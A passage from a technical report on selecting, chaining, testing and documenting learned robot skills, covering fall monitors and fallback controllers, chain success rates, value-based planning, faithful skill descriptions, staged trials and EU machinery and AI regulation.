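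A backup controller can prevent most falls if the alarm comes early enough. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes tests in which a simulated Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, was pushed while a conventional controller kept it standing. On average, the monitor predicted falls 0.42 seconds after the push began and 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. Switching to another controller at the alarm prevented 97 per cent of the falls. The false-alarm rate on the physical robot is unknown because the second controller took over at every alarm, so nobody could see whether the robot would have fallen without it. Warning times are also shorter when a robot is running than when it is standing.

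When a fall is unavoidable, the fallback can still reduce the damage. Meng and colleagues used PPO to train a policy that falls safely, with a large penalty for hitting the head or hands. In simulation, the policy reduced the peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with letting the walking controller continue, and the share of falls in which a protected part hit something dropped from 99 per cent to 0.7 per cent. On the physical robot, the peak impulse was 22 per cent lower than when the joints simply went slack. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs, where falls do some of the worst damage.

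Here a false alarm makes a healthy robot fall over. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. If the fallback costs the same whether or not the alarm is real, switching is worthwhile when

p × cost of the failure > cost of the fallback

If damage is proportional to peak contact force, a protective fall does about a third as much damage as an unprotected one, so triggering it is worthwhile only when p is above about a third. If the loss from a pause is a thousandth of the loss from a broken part, pausing is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.001. One in four of the monitor's alarms in the earlier example was real, so its p of 0.25 would be high enough to pause an arm but too low to trigger a protective fall.

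## What follows for selecting, combining and deploying learned skills?

Most people who deploy a robot did not train its policies. They decide which skills to use, in what order and under which conditions, often knowing little more than each skill's success rate. Those rates can be misleading, because ten skills that each succeed 95 per cent of the time can form a chain that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, 60 per cent or never, depending on the state in which each skill ends and what makes it fail.

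### Where one skill ends and the next begins

Robots carry out longer tasks by chaining skills, or running one after another. Each skill has to end inside the next one's competence region. Suppose one skill pushes a puck out of a corner and another picks it up. The push counts as a success if the puck stops within 5 centimetres of a mark, but the pick-up works only within 3 centimetres of it. Both skills can have high success rates when tested separately, but the chain still fails whenever the puck stops between 3 and 5 centimetres from the mark. *LodeStar* (2025) calls this a "hand-off" failure.

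*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, compares a skill's policy to a funnel because it takes the robot from many states to a few desired ones. The wide end is the initiation set, the states from which the skill can start, and the narrow end is the skill's goal. For a chain of skills to work, the narrow end of each funnel must lie inside the wide end of the next.

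Engineers can retrain the second skill to start wherever the first one ends, change the rewards so that the end of the first matches the start of the second, or train a short policy to move the robot from one to the other. According to *LodeStar*, these methods typically need a lot of extra practice, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation. *SkillWeave* (2026) instead steers the end of the first skill towards the states in which demonstrations of the second one began, and stops trying after a set number of steps. It describes these states only by the positions of the robot's wrist, arm and hand, so the robot could reach one of them and the hand-off could still fail if the object has slipped in its fingers.

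*Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that chaining skills has worked mainly in slow tabletop tasks. A robot arm can pause between skills, but when a robot walks and handles objects at the same time, its momentum and changing contacts make it hard to define a stable state in which one skill can end and another begin. The paper's method therefore trains one policy for all phases of the task. This avoids switching between policies, but probably makes it harder to reuse a phase in a different task.

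### Ten skills at 95 per cent

The success rate of a chain is

P(chain) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

where P(2 | 1) is the probability that skill 2 succeeds after skill 1 has succeeded. Separate tests measure only P(1), P(2) and so on, from starting states that the tester chose. Ten skills that each score 95 per cent in such tests can give very different chains:

| Why the skills fail | Success rate of the chain |
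| --- | --- |
| Each fails at random, independently of the others | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| One hidden condition makes them all fail | 95% |
| Each fails in a different 5% of conditions | 50% |
| One skill always ends outside the next one's competence region | 0% |

For the second row, suppose the table is wet in 5 per cent of runs, and every skill fails on a wet table but never on a dry one. If the first skill succeeds, the table must be dry, so the other nine succeed too.

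The best remedy also depends on why the skills fail. If failures are independent and do no harm, retrying each failed skill once raises the chain's success rate from 60 to about 97.5 per cent. If a wet table causes the failures, the retry also fails, but checking the table once before starting would avoid every failed run.

Testing the whole chain takes far fewer trials than testing each skill thoroughly. If failures are independent, each skill in a chain of ten must succeed 99.5 per cent of the time for the chain to succeed 95 per cent of the time. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 600 trials without a failure for one skill, or 6,000 for all ten. About 60 runs of the chain without a failure would show that it fails at most 5 per cent of the time, and these runs also test the hand-offs between skills and account for any shared causes of failure.

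The result applies only to that chain, though. Ten skills can form 90 ordered pairs, each with its own hand-off. Testing the routine makes sense for a robot that will only repeat it, but combining skills in new ways also requires a method for predicting which combinations will work.

### Planning with learned value functions

*STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) uses the skills' own value functions to make this prediction. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up an L-shaped hook and use it to pull a distant block closer. The easiest grasp may leave too little of the hook free to reach the block, so the robot has to choose a grasp that will also work for the pull.

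Each skill combines a ready-made movement with a policy that sets the movement's four adjustable numbers, such as the position and angle of a grasp. The policy chooses these numbers once per attempt and receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, so its action value Q(s, a) estimates the probability of success. The researchers trained each skill separately with SAC and used the same data to train a model that predicts the state after the skill runs.

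For a sequence of H skills, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H)

where the models predict every state after the first. Suppose the easiest grasp of the hook succeeds 99 per cent of the time but leaves only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the block, while an awkward grasp gives 90 per cent for both steps. The products are about 0.10 and 0.81, so the planner chooses the awkward grasp. Adding the values instead could hide a certain failure. Nine values of 1 and one of 0 have the same sum as ten values of 0.9, but their products are 0 and 0.35.

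To find a good plan, the planner samples many sets of actions close to those the policies suggest, keeps the best and samples again around them. In two fairly simple tasks, this succeeded almost as often as a planner that tried its plans in the simulator, and it ran about 10,000 times faster. The team then tested STAP on nine tasks with 4 to 10 skills each. In six, it matched or beat a method trained specifically for each task, although STAP's skills had never been trained on any of these sequences. In the thesis that includes Sentinel, Agia extends the approach to tasks described in ordinary language.

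Good plans depend on accurate values. Because the planner searches for the highest product of values, it tends to pick unfamiliar states that a critic overrates. Agia and colleagues tested this with a packing task in which some objects on the table were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, which never happened in training. Discarding the plans with the most uncertain values greatly improved success. In a hook task, the planner succeeded 97 per cent of the time without this filter and slightly less often with it, presumably because the filter discarded some good plans.

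Such a filter can detect a tipped-over block, but probably not an unusually heavy one. The planner's states describe where objects are but not what they weigh, so a state with a heavy block resembles those the critic was trained on, and the critic may assign it a wrong value with high confidence.

Hidden conditions also make it wrong to multiply the skills' values to estimate a plan's chance of success. Suppose one plan has ten skills, each with a value of 0.95, which all fail together when the table is wet and otherwise succeed, but the state doesn't record whether the table is wet. Another plan has two skills, each with a value of 0.8, which fail independently. The products are 0.60 and 0.64, so the planner chooses the second plan, although the first would succeed 95 per cent of the time.

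### Correcting skills while they run

STAP uses the skills as they are, whereas Qi, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Simple to Complex Skills*, trained a second policy that switches between skills and corrects them. Their four-fingered, 16-joint robot hand has to turn an object to a requested orientation, and the existing skills can rotate the object about one axis at a time. Twenty times a second, the new policy chooses a direction of rotation or tells the hand to stop, and adds a correction to the skill's joint targets. The policy also receives feedback from the skill, as numbers that encode the object's shape and physical properties.

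In simulation, this policy, built on existing skills, and one trained from scratch both succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when readings of the object's position and orientation contained small errors. With much larger errors in the test, the policy built on existing skills still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, while the one trained from scratch failed completely. The policy built on existing skills also coped better with altered physics and most new shapes, although the other did slightly better with a tennis ball and an apple.

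Reusing skills alone was not enough. The next table compares versions of the system when the readings had small errors and when the robot estimated positions from its joints and the skill's feedback.

| Policy | Small reading errors | Estimated positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch | 87% | 52% |
| Existing skills only | 76% | 58% |
| Skills plus corrections | 84% | 69% |
| Skills plus corrections and feedback | 88% | 75% |

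A planner with hand-written rules for choosing the axis did much worse than either learned policy, because the skills don't always behave as the rule-writer expected. Even good skills may therefore perform poorly when a simple script calls them.

The tests on the physical hand also allow a rare check of whether success rates multiply when skills are chained. Qi and colleagues tested six objects, with 30 trials per object for turns about one axis and 20 for turns about two. If the two turns failed independently and each was as hard as a single turn, the two-axis success rate would be the square of the one-axis rate.

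| Object | One axis | Square of that rate | Two axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis ball | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| Lemon | 87% | 75% | 85% |
| Squishy object | 80% | 64% | 75% |
| Ball with holes | 77% | 59% | 65% |
| Soft cube | 73% | 54% | 60% |
| Tiny cube | 70% | 49% | 38% |

For five of the six objects, the hand's success rate on double turns was higher than the square of its rate on single turns, as would be expected if the two turns shared causes of failure. But with so few trials, chance could explain each difference. The double turns may also have been easier, because they were 90 degrees per axis while some of the single turns were 180 degrees.

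The method requires that the object doesn't slip against the fingers, so all the rotation skills share this hidden condition. An oily object could make every skill fail at once, leaving a policy that chooses among them with no good option.

### An honest description of a skill

A robot that chooses skills needs a description of where each one works. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, state what makes such a description reliable. Let W be the set of starting observations from which a skill succeeds with at least a required probability, and let A be the set that its description advertises. The description is faithful if

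A ⊆ W

which means that every advertised condition lies within the true success region. It is informative if A also covers most of W. If a pushing skill works for masses up to 12 but its description advertises 20, the robot will try to push a puck of mass 18 and fail. If the description advertises only 4, the robot will refuse pucks that it could move.

A and W contain observations, so the robot can check the condition only for things it can sense. The person who installs the robot has to check hidden parameters such as mass, for example by weighing the pucks, and needs a description that includes mass to do so.

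To test how much descriptions help, Jiang and colleagues built a library with several policies for each skill, all of which had learned from demonstrations. A language model chose the policies for five simulated tasks, such as moving blocks between a drawer and a pad. For each policy, it could read

- which features of the scene the policy was designed to depend on
- which states it should start and end in
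- the range of starting states in its training
- how it had done in tests.

They then hid this information and left only the names of the skills and instructions for calling them. The policies stayed the same, but the success rate with objects outside their demonstrated positions fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Successes in 16 new combinations of skills fell from eight to two. This is good evidence that documentation affects performance, although the robot failed half the time even with the documentation.

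The information about design was sometimes more useful than the list of tested conditions. One policy had learned to put back an empty container. Its description showed that the policy's actions didn't depend on the container's contents, so the language model successfully used it for a full one. Such a guess is riskier on a physical robot, where a full container weighs more.

Test results from the wrong conditions could also be worse than none. The researchers had tested the policies only from starting states in the demonstrations. In a peg-insertion task, these results led the language model to avoid a useful policy, and it succeeded in one of eight attempts with objects in new positions. Without the test results and the extra policies designed in response to them, it succeeded in all eight.

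### What to ask for and what to test

A buyer can ask the supplier for the same kind of description, extended to physical conditions. For the pushing skill, it might look like this:

| Information | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Training ranges | Masses from 1 to 20, friction from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Tested conditions | 200 trials at each of six masses, with the failures at each mass |
| Known failures | Masses above 12; tall pucks hit an obstacle in the box |
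| Start and end | Starts with the gripper within 10 cm of the puck; ends with the puck at rest within 5 cm of the mark |
| Conditions never varied | Wet tables, worn motors |
| Exact version tested | Network weights, controller gains, gripper fingers, camera position |

Training ranges and tested conditions need separate rows, because a policy trained on a mass of 20 may not have learned to move it. Maps like those from IV-Posterior or GoFlow, along with success rates, could fill in much of the row for tested conditions. The controller gains belong in the list because changing them changes the force that the same joint target produces.

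A staged trial can then limit the damage from whatever the description leaves out:

1. Measure the loads, surfaces and delays at the site and compare them with the tested conditions.
2. Run each skill alone with a person ready to stop it, mostly near the edges of its advertised range.
3. Run the hand-offs and then the whole chain, and count the failures.
4. Let the robot work unsupervised where a failure would be cheap, with a runtime monitor and a fallback controller, before moving it to riskier work.

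The trials should cover many days. If the floor is wet on 5 per cent of days, 60 runs in one afternoon have a 5 per cent chance of including a wet floor, while one run on each of 60 days has a 95 per cent chance.

Any change to the robot or its surroundings can invalidate earlier test results, as Dai and colleagues showed by moving a camera. New gripper fingers affect every skill that involves gripping, so all of those skills need retesting, even those with a long record of success. Changing the network weights means repeating the whole trial.

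### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, will apply from 20 January 2027 to most robots sold in the EU for work. It requires that errors in a machine's control logic don't lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer can rarely prove this for a neural network alone, but may be able to meet the requirement by adding ordinary safeguards, such as a fence or a separate system that limits the robot's speed.

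Some requirements apply specifically to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can act with some autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

It is debatable whether a policy that has stopped learning is "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it is, because its behaviour evolved during training, and concludes that most machine-learning components will probably have to meet the stricter requirements. A court or regulator could disagree.

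The strictest procedure applies to learned safety functions, meaning those that protect people from a risk. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform such functions. A typical example would be a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near. A policy that only puts pucks in a box isn't meant to protect anyone, so it wouldn't count under this definition.

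The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of them no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant duties into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These include risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

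These duties apply to a machine only if it meets two conditions, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The AI must protect people or property, or be able to endanger them if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides independent assessment. A walking policy could meet the first condition, because a falling humanoid can injure someone, and still not meet the second. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

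In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) noted that no harmonised standards under the regulation yet dealt with AI. So even the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't yet give manufacturers a harmonised way to show that a learned safety function complies with the regulation. Until standards under the regulation cover AI, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards, once those exist.

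The Machinery Regulation requires instructions that cover the machine's intended use, known kinds of misuse, remaining risks and the conditions in which it stays stable. For a walking robot, those stability conditions nearly describe its competence region. Retraining a robot after sale can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for the retraining and it increases a risk enough to require new protective measures.

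None of these requirements obliges a manufacturer to explain a network's weights. The closest rule in the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". A model-free walking policy has no plan to display, but the program that chooses the robot's skills could show that the robot is about to fetch a box because a shelf is empty. An operator may find that more useful than an explanation of 12 joint targets.
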